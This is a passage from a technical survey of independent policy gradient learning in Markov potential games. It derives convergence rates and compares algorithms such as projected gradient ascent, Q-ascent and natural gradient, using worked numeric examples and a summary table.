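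In matching pennies, no function has the agents' entries as its gradient. If $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of heads, the first player's payoff is $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ and the second player's payoff is its negative. The first player's entry, the derivative of its payoff with respect to $x$, is $4y - 2$, which rises by 4 per unit of $y$. The second player's entry, the derivative of its payoff with respect to $y$, is $2 - 4x$, which falls by 4 per unit of $x$. These two rates would have to be equal if the entries formed the gradient of a smooth function. *Gradient play in stochastic games* identifies the lack of such a function as a major difficulty in proving convergence for general Markov games.

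Step 2 is to show that the agents can project separately. The squared distance between two joint policies is the sum of the squared distances between the individual agents' policies, so the nearest valid joint policy consists of each agent's own nearest valid policy. This is true in every game. In a Markov potential game, it makes the simultaneous updates exactly the same as those a central computer would produce by running projected gradient ascent on $\Phi$.

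This equivalence assumes that all agents use the same step size. The argument still holds if their step sizes differ, as long as each is small enough, because every agent still increases $\Phi$ by changing its own policy. It also covers weighted Markov potential games, where the change in $\Phi$ is a positive constant $w_i$ times the change in agent $i$'s value, because the weight has the same effect as a different step size.

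Leonardos and colleagues also claim eventual convergence, without a rate, for ordinal Markov potential games. In these games, when one agent changes its policy, the resulting changes in its value and in $\Phi$ need only have the same sign. They argue that gradient ascent on a differentiable $\Phi$ converges to stationary points of $\Phi$. But in an ordinal game the agents' gradients need not be components of the gradient of $\Phi$, so the agents may not be performing gradient ascent on $\Phi$.

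### Why small simultaneous steps raise the potential

The first section described a game with actions A and B in which simultaneous switching fails. The potential is 0 at (A, A), 2 at (A, B), 3 at (B, A) and −1 at (B, B). Suppose both agents receive the potential as their payoff. If they play B with probabilities $x$ and $y$, then

$$\Phi = 3x + 2y - 6xy.$$

At (A, A), agent 1 would gain 3 by switching and agent 2 would gain 2. With $\eta = 1$, both switch completely at every update, so they cycle between (A, A) and (B, B) forever.

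Let $\eta = 0.1$. Agent 1's table changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.3)$, which projects to $(0.85, 0.15)$. Agent 2's table becomes $(0.9, 0.1)$. The agents' separate contributions raise $\Phi$ by $0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65$, while the interaction term $-6xy$ lowers it by only 0.09. Halving both moves would halve the contributions but quarter the interaction term, so agents can move simultaneously and still raise $\Phi$ if their steps are small enough. After nine updates, the agents reach (B, A), where $\Phi = 3$.

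Step 3 makes this precise using smoothness. A function is $\beta$-smooth if moving a distance $r$ changes its gradient by at most $\beta r$. In this game $\beta$ is about 3.3. Step sizes up to $1/\beta$, here about 0.3, cannot lower $\Phi$. For Markov potential games in general, Leonardos and colleagues give

$$\beta = \frac{2 n \gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has. The constant grows linearly with the number of agents, because a change by any one agent can alter every other agent's gradient.

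The third power of $1-\gamma$ comes from delayed effects. The value is a discounted sum over time, which can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Each derivative adds another factor of up to this size, because a policy change at one time affects all later times. Smoothness concerns second derivatives, so three such factors multiply. For the agent that stays with probability $p$, the second derivative of its value is $2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma p)^3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 1.62 when the agent always leaves and 1,620 when it always stays. The bound has to cover the worst case, so its step size is far smaller than necessary for most policies.

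The factor $\gamma$ in the numerator cannot be right when $\gamma$ is small, because it gives $\beta = 0$ at $\gamma = 0$, and the game above shows that gradients can change in one-shot games. *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses $2\sum_i |A_i|/(1-\gamma)^3$, which stays positive at $\gamma = 0$. The two constants are almost the same when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the agents have equally many actions.

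With $\eta = 1/\beta$, each update raises the potential by a definite amount:

$$\Phi(\pi^{(t+1)}) - \Phi(\pi^{(t)}) \ge \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\|G^{(t)}\|^2, \qquad G^{(t)} = \frac{\pi^{(t+1)} - \pi^{(t)}}{\eta}.$$

Away from the boundary, $G^{(t)}$ is the gradient minus the part that would change the sum of the probabilities in a state. At the boundary, the projection also removes any part that would make a probability negative. If $G^{(t)} = 0$, the update leaves the joint policy unchanged, and the policy is stationary.

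Step 4 adds up these increases over $T$ updates. The total cannot exceed the range of the potential, $\Phi_{\max} - \Phi_{\min}$, so at least one update must satisfy

$$\|G^{(t)}\|^2 \le \frac{2\beta(\Phi_{\max} - \Phi_{\min})}{T}.$$

To halve $\|G\|$, the agents therefore need four times as many updates, which is where the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate comes from.

The last joint policy is not necessarily the best one, because the largest gain available to any agent can rise temporarily even though the potential never falls. *Gradient play in stochastic games* reports such rises in simulations of a two-agent coordination game. The paper bounds the average squared gain over all $T$ updates by $\epsilon^2$, so a joint policy chosen at random from the run has a squared gain of at most $3\epsilon^2$ with probability at least two thirds. The gain also tends to zero if the updates continue forever.

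### Why a stationary point is a Nash equilibrium

At a stationary point, no agent can raise its value to first order by slightly changing its own policy, while a Nash equilibrium also rules out gains from large changes. For a general function, the first condition does not imply the second, because there may be a higher peak elsewhere. The previous section showed that a joint policy that maximizes the potential is a Nash equilibrium, but gradient ascent may stop at a stationary point that does not maximize it. The proof therefore needs the stronger fact that every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium.

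If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its value is generally not concave in its policy, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows with an example, so concavity cannot be used to show that a stationary point is a maximum. The paper instead proves a property called gradient domination, which bounds how far a policy's value is from optimal in terms of the steepest slope available at that policy.

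The proof uses the averaged advantage $\bar A_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) = \bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) - V_i^{\pi}(s)$. This is what agent $i$ gains by taking $a_i$ once in state $s$ instead of following its policy there. Suppose the agent switches to $\pi_i'$, and let $\pi' = (\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$. Its total gain is exactly

$$J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i \mid s)\,\bar A_i^{\pi}(s,a_i).$$

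This identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the gain from a large policy change in terms of one-step advantages measured under the old policy.

The gradient contains the same advantages with different weights. The largest improvement that it predicts for agent $i$, treating the value as linear, is

$$\max_{\bar\pi_i}\,(\bar\pi_i - \pi_i)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i^{\pi}(s,a_i).$$

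The true gain weights each state by how often the agents visit it after the deviation, and the gradient weights it by how often they visit it now. The best advantage in a state is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under the current policy. Replacing one set of weights with the other can therefore change the sum by at most the largest ratio between them:

$$J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \max_s \frac{d^{\pi'}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)} \;\max_{\bar\pi_i}\,(\bar\pi_i - \pi_i)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi).$$

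If no feasible change to an agent's policy increases its value to first order, the right-hand side is zero and the agent cannot gain by deviating. When this holds for every agent, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives a related single-agent result by comparing the gradient with an update from policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to better actions.

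The ratio matters because an agent gets no gradient from a state it never visits. Suppose an agent in state 1 can stay for a reward of 0.1 or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. In state 2 it chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, and then returns to state 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always stays has a value of 1. If it would choose the reward of 0 in state 2, going there once lowers its value to 0.81. Because it never visits state 2, it also has no gradient for its choice there. The policy is therefore a stationary point, although alternating between the states and taking the reward of 1 would be worth 4.7.

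If play starts in state 2 one time in a hundred, the policy is no longer stationary. The largest improvement according to the gradient is still only 0.01, though switching to the better policy gains 3.7. The better policy visits state 2 about 474 times as often as the current one, so the inequality allows a gain of up to 4.7. A policy can therefore be nearly stationary but far from optimal, unless the starting distribution gives enough weight to the states that a better policy visits often.

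*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves, without using a potential, that stationary points and Nash equilibria are the same in every finite Markov game where every state has a positive visitation probability under every joint policy. A starting distribution that gives every state positive probability guarantees this condition. Showing that every equilibrium is stationary is the easier direction, because an agent could gain by deviating if a small change to its policy raised its value to first order.

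Even without a potential, the stationary points of independent policy gradient are the Nash equilibria. In matching pennies, the only stationary point is the equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly. But the agents no longer have a reason to get there, and a later section looks at what they do instead. The equivalence between stationary points and Nash equilibria also depends on the policies being tabular. *Gradient play in stochastic games* notes that in one-shot games with continuous actions, gradient methods can have stationary points that are not Nash equilibria.

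Gradient domination guarantees a globally optimal policy when there is a single agent, but with several agents it rules out only unilateral improvements. Two agents can be at a stationary point of $\Phi$ where both would gain by changing their policies together, as at the hare equilibrium of the stag hunt.

### The iteration bound

To turn the five steps into a number, we need to know how unevenly play covers the states. Leonardos and colleagues use the distribution mismatch coefficient

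$$D = \max_{\pi}\max_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\rho(s)},$$

which compares the visitation distribution with the starting distribution. A joint policy always visits a state at least $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ of the time, so the ratio in the gradient domination inequality is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$. If no feasible direction of length 1 has a slope above $\delta$, the paper concludes that the joint policy is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium with $\epsilon = \sqrt{S}\,D\,\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $S$ now stands for the number of states.

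Their theorem says that with step size $\eta = 1/\beta$ and any starting policies, the agents reach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium at some point within

$$T = \frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2\,S\,A_{\max}\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2}$$

updates. Here $\Phi_{\max}$ stands for the range of the potential.

Consider a tiny game with two agents, two states and two actions per agent. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $D = 2$, $\Phi_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The bound is then

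$$T = \frac{16 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 1}{0.1^5 \times 0.1^2} \approx 4.6 \text{ billion}.$$

The size of the game contributes little to this number. The numerator is 461, the accuracy contributes a factor of 100, and the discount factor contributes a factor of 100,000. Three of the five powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ come from smoothness, and two come from converting a small slope into a small gain from deviating. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the bound to about 500 trillion.

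Even these figures are optimistic. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, each agent's value can range from −10 to 10. The potential of a two-agent game can therefore vary by as much as 40, which would make the bound 40 times larger. The mismatch coefficient also tends to grow with the number of states. If all states are equally likely at the start, $D$ can be as large as $S$, so $D^2S$ can reach $S^3$, which is 8 for two states and a million for a hundred.

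*Gradient play in stochastic games* obtains

$$T = \frac{64\,M^2\,(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min})\,S\sum_i |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $M$ is the largest ratio between the visitation distributions of any two joint policies. This appears to depend less on $\gamma$, but $M$ can itself be as large as $D/(1-\gamma)$, which brings back the two missing powers.

Both bounds scale well with the number of agents. A central learner that stores a probability for every joint action needs a table that grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, the table has 1,024 entries per state, compared with 20 for all the independent agents combined. The corresponding bounds grow in proportion to these table sizes. However, the central learner is guaranteed a global optimum, while the independent agents are guaranteed only a Nash equilibrium.

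In practice, agents can take much larger steps than the theorem allows. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents choosing among four facilities, where more crowded facilities gave higher rewards. If more than four agents chose the same facility, the game moved to a state with much lower rewards until they spread out again. For this game, the theorem gives a step size of about $10^{-8}$. With a step size of $10^{-4}$, the agents reached the expected equilibrium in all ten runs, but with $10^{-3}$ they did not converge consistently.

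This experiment is only indirect evidence about the theorem. The agents' actions determine when the state changes, so the condition of agent-independent transitions does not hold, and a congestion game in each state does not by itself guarantee a potential.

### Learning from sampled play

So far each agent has known its exact gradient, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the other agents' policies. Real learners have to estimate it from play. Leonardos and colleagues have the agents play one episode that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The chance of reaching step $t$ is $\gamma^t$, so the expected total reward equals the discounted value. Each agent then multiplies its total reward by

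$$\sum_k \nabla \log \pi_i(a_{i,k} \mid s_k),$$

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. On average, this gives the correct gradient.

However, the estimate can vary enormously, because each time the agent takes an action, the sum gains a term equal to one divided by that action's probability. Suppose an episode has one step, the total reward is 1, and an action has probability 0.001. The estimate for that action is 1,000 if the agent takes it and zero otherwise. Its average is correct, but its average square is 1,000, and the average square grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the probability is exactly zero, the agent never tries the action and learns nothing about it.

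The agents therefore have to explore, so each one follows its table with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. Every action then has probability at least $\alpha/A_{\max}$, and the average square of the estimate is at most proportional to $1/\alpha$. But the random actions keep the agents away from an exact equilibrium. In Leonardos and colleagues' analysis, exploration adds an error proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so they set $\alpha = \epsilon^2$, which makes this error proportional to $\epsilon$.

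The $1/\epsilon^6$ rate follows from balancing progress against noise:

- Until the agents are close to an equilibrium, the relevant slope is at least proportional to $\epsilon$, so an update with step size $\eta$ raises the potential by an amount proportional to $\eta\epsilon^2$.
- Noise can lower the potential by an amount proportional to $\eta^2/\alpha$, which is $\eta^2/\epsilon^2$.
- For progress to outweigh noise, $\eta$ must be proportional to $\epsilon^4$. Each update then raises the potential by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^6$.

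Since the potential is bounded, the agents need at most a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$. Halving $\epsilon$ makes this bound 64 times larger, compared with 4 times larger for exact gradients.

The constant in their theorem, however, cannot be right. The stated bound is

$$\frac{48\,D^4\,S^2\,A_{\max}\,\Phi_{\max}\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma^3\,\epsilon^6}.$$

For the tiny game this gives about 840 million, fewer than the 4.6 billion for exact gradients, and the number falls towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The proof bounds the length of a step but should bound the length divided by the step size. Correcting this adds powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ but none of $1/\epsilon$, so the $1/\epsilon^6$ rate is unchanged.

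*Gradient play in stochastic games* reaches the same rate with a different method. The agents hold their policies fixed for a long stretch of play, while each agent estimates its averaged decision process using only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Each agent then calculates its gradient from this model, and all agents update together. The method also needs exploration, with $\alpha$ proportional to $\epsilon$. An accurate enough gradient estimate takes on the order of $1/(\epsilon^2\alpha^2)$ samples, or $1/\epsilon^4$. The agents need about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, so the total number of samples is again proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$.

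This version's bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ and grows only logarithmically in $1/\delta$, whereas the high-probability bound of Leonardos and colleagues grows as $1/\delta^4$. This version also assumes more about the game, namely that from any state and under any policies, the agents have at least a fixed probability $\sigma$ of being in each state exactly $\tau$ steps later.

The constants are again enormous. Even with the most favourable values for the tiny game ($M = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$), the theorem requires more than $10^{20}$ steps of play before a single update. This is partly due to the moving target problem. Every update changes each agent's averaged decision process, so the agents cannot reuse old data as a single learner could.

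## Convergence rates and the equilibria reached

Most work since the first convergence proof has tried to make learning faster or to reduce the information it requires. Making an algorithm faster doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

The newer bounds mostly concern the Nash regret, which is the largest gain any agent could get by deviating, averaged over all updates. If this average is at most $\epsilon$, at least one joint policy along the way is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, but the agents can't tell which one without comparing their possible gains. A last-iterate guarantee is more useful in practice because it covers the agents' final policies.

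### Dropping the visitation weight

In the ordinary policy gradient, each action's value is multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to the state, so agents learn slowly in states they rarely visit. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove this weight:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(\cdot \mid s) = \mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i^{(t)}(\cdot \mid s) + \eta\,\bar Q_i^{\pi^{(t)}}(s,\cdot)\big).$$

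This update, projected Q-ascent, solves the two-state example from the previous section, in which an agent stayed in state 1 for a reward of 0.1 and never learned to take the reward of 1 in state 2 because it never went there. With $\eta = 0.1$, each update raises the probability of choosing the better action in state 2 by 0.05, even if the agent never visits that state. After five updates, moving to state 2 is worth 1.035 and staying is worth 1, so the agent starts to move.

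The example assumes the agent has exact action values for a state it never visits. An agent that learns from its own play gets no data from that state, so it still needs a starting distribution that covers the state.

Projected Q-ascent doesn't follow the gradient of $\Phi$, so the smoothness argument no longer applies. Ding and colleagues instead use the performance difference lemma to compare the effect of all agents moving at once with the effects of their separate moves. They bound the interaction between the moves in two ways, which gives two iteration bounds (up to constant factors):

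$$\frac{\tilde D^2 n^2 A_{\max}^2 C}{(1-\gamma)^9\epsilon^4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\min(D,S)^4\, n\, A_{\max}\, C}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $C$ is the range of the potential, $D$ is the distribution mismatch coefficient and $S$ is the number of states. $\tilde D$ is the mismatch relative to the most favourable reference distribution and is at most $\min(D,S)$.

These bounds can stay finite with infinitely many states. For example, $D = 1$ regardless of the number of states if actions don't affect transitions and play starts from the long-run distribution of states. But the second bound is not always an improvement, because when $D = S$ it grows as $S^4$, while the original bound's factor $D^2S$ grows as $S^3$.

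*Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) proves a better bound for the same update, with $\tilde D$ in place of $\min(D,S)^4$. It uses the narrower definition of a Markov potential game, in which the potential is a discounted sum of $\phi(s,a)$, and this extra structure improves the provable rate.

### Learning from features instead of tables

Ding and colleagues also replace each agent's table of action values with a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state and the agent's own action, so the agent learns $d$ weights regardless of the number of states.

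To estimate the weights, the agents play until a random stopping time, chosen so that each state is selected with the right visitation probability. Each agent then adds up its rewards until a second random stopping time. On average, this sum equals the value of the action it took in the selected state. After $K$ such samples, each agent fits its weights by linear regression and updates its policy.

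The regression adds an error proportional to $K^{-1/3}$ to the Nash regret, where $K$ is the number of samples per update, so each update needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ samples. With about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, the total number of samples is proportional to $1/\epsilon^5$, compared with $1/\epsilon^6$ in the first proofs.

The main assumption is that the features represent $\bar Q_i$ exactly under every joint policy. This is demanding because $\bar Q_i$ changes whenever another agent changes its policy. A tabular representation always satisfies the assumption, so the improvement to $1/\epsilon^5$ also applies to ordinary finite games.

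### The natural policy gradient

Neural networks usually produce action probabilities through the softmax function. The agent stores an unrestricted number $\theta_i(s,a_i)$ for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_i(s,a_i)}$. No projection is necessary, but the gradient with respect to $\theta_i(s,a_i)$ is

$$\frac{d^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

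This is small if the agents rarely visit the state, and also if the agent rarely takes the action.

The natural policy gradient corrects for both. It measures the size of an update by how much the action probabilities change, rather than by how much the numbers $\theta_i$ change. In technical terms, it multiplies the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For softmax tables, this cancels the visitation weight and the action probability, leaving

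$$\theta_i^{(t+1)}(s,a_i) = \theta_i^{(t)}(s,a_i) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\bar A_i^{(t)}(s,a_i).$$

In terms of probabilities, the update multiplies each $\pi_i^{(t)}(a_i \mid s)$ by

$$e^{\eta\,\bar A_i^{(t)}(s,a_i)/(1-\gamma)}$$

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 in each state. Game theorists know this rule as multiplicative weights.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating, consider an agent that initially defects with probability 0.001 and learns with $\eta = 0.1$. The ordinary softmax gradient needs about 5,000 updates to raise this probability to one half, while the natural gradient needs about 70. An agent that stores its probabilities directly, as in the first proof, needs only ten. The natural gradient therefore reduces a slowdown that comes from softmax and doesn't affect direct storage. It also removes the visitation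 weight, which slows both ordinary softmax and direct storage.

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the last iterate converges to a Nash equilibrium if the step size is small enough, but doesn't give a rate.

Fox and colleagues have to rule out convergence to fixed points that are not equilibria. The update multiplies each probability by a positive number, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Every deterministic joint policy is therefore a fixed point, including non-equilibria such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. To exclude these limits, they assume that every action starts with positive probability. If the policies converged to a joint policy that isn't an equilibrium, some action would have a positive advantage there while its probability tended to zero. But close to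 that limit, each update would raise the action's probability, so it could not tend to zero.

Despite the "always" in the title, the proof also assumes that fixed points are isolated, meaning that none has others arbitrarily close to it. The second section's game with matching pennies in one state violates this assumption, because every probability of heads gives the same value, so the fixed points form a continuous set.

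### A faster rate and what it depends on

*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the natural gradient can reach an average gap of $\epsilon$ in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$. *Gradient play in stochastic games* had argued that such methods lose their single-agent speed advantage when several agents learn.

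The $1/\epsilon^2$ rate of the original proof comes from updates that raise the potential in proportion to the square of the largest available gain. Sun and colleagues find conditions under which the potential rises in proportion to the gain itself. These conditions involve two quantities:

- $\delta$ is the smallest difference in value between an agent's best and second-best actions in any state.
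- $c$ is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions, in any state and at any point in the run.

Suppose four agents play a one-shot game with $c = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.5$, using the theorem's step size of 0.25. Each update captures at least 3% of the sum of the gains each agent could make by switching to its best action while the others didn't change. The potential rises by at least half of the captured amount.

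Both quantities can be very small. In the stag hunt, an agent's two actions are equally good when its partner hunts the stag with probability two thirds. A run that passes close to this point has a $\delta$ close to zero, which makes the bound nearly useless. Sun and colleagues therefore add a version that requires only that $\delta$ have a positive limit. This version includes a waiting time of unspecified length before $\delta$ settles near its limit.

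Their simulations are more encouraging. In a game with random shared rewards, where the three agents had three, four and five actions, $\delta$ approached a positive number and $c$ approached 1. When $\delta$ came close to zero during a run, learning didn't slow down.

### Scaling to many agents

Alatur and colleagues treat Q-ascent and the natural gradient as two cases of policy mirror descent. In each state, an agent chooses the policy that maximises

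$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\bar Q_i^{(t)}(s,a_i) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_i^{(t)}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Squared Euclidean distance (with a factor of one half) gives projected Q-ascent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures relative changes in probability, gives the natural gradient. Their iteration bounds are

$$\frac{288\,\phi_{\max}^2\,\tilde D \sum_i |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12\,\phi_{\max}^2\,\tilde D\,\sqrt n}{(1-\gamma)^4\,c\,\epsilon^2},$$

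where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of $\phi(s,a)$.

The bound for the natural gradient grows with the square root of the number of agents and doesn't depend directly on the number of actions. For 100 agents with ten actions each, the first bound contains a factor of 288,000 and the natural gradient bound a factor of $120/c$, so the natural gradient bound is smaller as long as $c$ exceeds about 1/2,400. With uniform starting policies, $c$ is at least 0.1 at first, but its minimum over the whole run can't be determined from the rules of the game.

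Sun and colleagues' bound also grows as $\sqrt n$ but depends on $\delta$ too. Both results assume isolated fixed points and exact action values. Alatur and colleagues leave last-iterate guarantees and learning from samples as open problems.

Another way to deal with $c$ is to penalise probabilities close to zero. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) does this with a logarithmic penalty and obtains a $1/\epsilon^2$ rate that doesn't contain $c$. The penalty keeps the agents slightly away from an exact equilibrium, and in Sun and colleagues' simulations the penalised methods made good progress at first but stopped before reaching one.

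Chen and colleagues also analyse a method that updates one agent's policy at a time. In each round, every agent computes an approximate best response to the others' current policies, but only the agent with the largest gain keeps its new policy. If no agent finds a gain above $\epsilon/2$, the joint policy is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the update raises the potential by more than $\epsilon/2$, so there can be at most $2(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min})/\epsilon$ updates. Each approximate best response takes $4/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ natural gradient steps.

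For the tiny game in the previous section, where independent policy gradient had a bound of 4.6 billion updates, this comes to 20 rounds of 4,000 steps, or 80,000 steps in total. The count assumes that each agent starts its search from uniform probabilities, because an agent needs more steps if its policy almost rules out the best action. The agents must also take turns and compare their gains, so they no longer learn independently.

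### Average rewards, constraints and weaker feedback

Discounting suits tasks where early rewards matter more. For a data centre or a road network that runs indefinitely, the long-run average reward may be a better objective. The discounted bounds are not useful for that objective because they go to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games*, replace the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a measure of how long the starting state affects play. This measure is the largest value of $1/(1-|\lambda_2|)$ over all joint policies, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the transition matrix under a joint policy. The agents need a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ with exact gradients, and about $1/\epsilon^5$ samples when they learn from a single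 continuous run of play.

The constants can be enormous. If a game has two states and play stays in the current one with probability 0.99, then $\lambda_2 = 0.98$ and the measure is 50. The sample bound contains the ninth power of this measure, about $2 \times 10^{15}$. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other under every joint policy, which excludes games where agents can avoid a state forever.

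Cheng and colleagues also identify a gap in Leonardos and colleagues' analysis of sampled play. That analysis bounds the possible gains from deviating from a policy computed with the exact gradient, but the agents move to a policy computed with an estimate of it. Cheng and colleagues close the gap for their own algorithm by bounding the distance between the two policies.

Some games also have constraints, such as a limit on total pollution. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) describes a method by Jordan and colleagues that finds approximate equilibria of such games from noisy gradients. The agents still learn independently, using proximal-point-type updates that keep each new policy close to the previous one.

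In most sample-based methods, agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data. Etesami reports that Maheshwari and colleagues (2022) avoid these pauses by using two update speeds. After every step of play, each agent uses its own payoff to update its estimate of the action values, but it changes its policy much more slowly, so the estimates can keep up with changes in the other agents' policies. The agents don't need to know the transition probabilities or see each other's payoffs, but they are only guaranteed to converge eventually.

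Other work has reduced the number of samples needed. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) reports that Mao and colleagues (2022) need on the order of $1/\epsilon^{4.5}$ samples, which they achieve by making the gradient estimates less noisy. Dong and colleagues, whose agents see only their own noisy payoffs, prove that the total Nash regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{4/5}$, so the average gap is at most $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^5$ rounds.

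The table gives the dependence on $\epsilon$. "Average" means the bound applies to the average gap or average squared gap, and so also to the best iterate.

| Method | Feedback | Updates or samples | Guarantee | Hidden constants and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, Leonardos and colleagues (2021) | Exact gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Best iterate | $D^2S$, $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ |
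| Projected gradient, Leonardos and colleagues (2021) | Sampled play | $1/\epsilon^6$ | Best iterate | Exploration, mismatch |
| Natural gradient, Fox and colleagues (2021) | Exact advantages | No rate | Last iterate | Isolated fixed points |
| Q-ascent, Ding and colleagues (2022) | Exact action values | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Average | $\min(D,S)^4$, $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ |
| Q-ascent with features, Ding and colleagues (2022) | Sampled play | $1/\epsilon^5$ | Average | Action values linear in the features |
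| Softmax with penalty, Chen and colleagues (2022) | Exact gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Best iterate | Squares of mismatch, states and actions |
| Best responses in turn, Chen and colleagues (2022) | Exact advantages, compared gains | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Final policy | Not independent |
| Two speeds, Maheshwari and colleagues (2022) | Own payoffs | No rate | Eventual convergence | Policies change much more slowly than estimates |
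| Natural gradient, Sun and colleagues (2023) | Exact advantages | $1/\epsilon$ | Average | $c$, $\delta$, isolated fixed points |
| Natural gradient, Alatur and colleagues (2024) | Exact action values | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Average | $\sqrt n$, $c$, isolated fixed points |
| Average reward, Cheng and colleagues (2024) | Exact gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Average | Speed of mixing, mismatch |
| Average reward, Cheng and colleagues (2024) | Sampled play | $1/\epsilon^5$ | Average | Ninth power of the mixing measure |

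More recent papers mostly extend the setting. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* studies games whose rewards and transitions change in response to the agents' policies, and finds in simulations that natural gradient methods handle these changes better. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies games where agents see only part of the state and their states evolve separately. The agents act on a short window of recent observations, and Etesami describes the complexity as quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Etesami's own bounds apply to games that only nearly have a potential, which a later section covers.

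### How fast agents converge in simulations

Fox and colleagues compared the natural gradient with projected gradient ascent in two games. The first, from Leonardos and colleagues, had eight agents, four facilities and two states. The natural gradient converged faster on average and in almost all of the ten runs.

The difference was much larger in the second game, where agents travel through a network of six junctions and each road becomes less rewarding as more agents use it. With four agents, projected gradient ascent converged in about 2,000 updates and the natural gradient in about 50. With five or more agents, projected gradient ascent did not converge within 3,000 updates, while the natural gradient converged in fewer than 100 even with eight agents.

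The visitation weight probably explains much of this difference. A state of the second game records every agent's position, so four agents have $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible states. With more states, the agents spend a smaller share of their time in each, which makes the ordinary gradient smaller. Both methods used a step size of 0.0001, which changes the policy much more when the update doesn't include this weight. Tuning the step sizes separately might have narrowed the gap, but when Sun and colleagues tuned them for both softmax methods in a version of the first game, the natural gradient was still the fastest.

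Neither experiment tests the theorem closely. For the first game, the theorem requires a step size below $4 \times 10^{-11}$, more than two million times smaller than the one Fox and colleagues used. They also measured the distance to the final policies rather than the gain from deviating. They argue that the second game has a potential by assuming that other agents' routes stay the same when one agent deviates, but every policy can respond to all agents' positions.

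### The starting point selects the equilibrium

*Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that in a Markov potential game with a non-constant potential $\Phi$, the strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of $\Phi$, and the fully mixed equilibria are saddle points. An equilibrium is strict if any agent who deviates alone does worse, and fully mixed if every agent plays every action with positive probability in every state.

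The stag hunt has both kinds. Its potential is 0 if both hunters hunt hare, −2 if only one does, and −1 if both hunt the stag. If they hunt the stag with probabilities $x$ and $y$, then

$$\Phi = 3xy - 2x - 2y.$$

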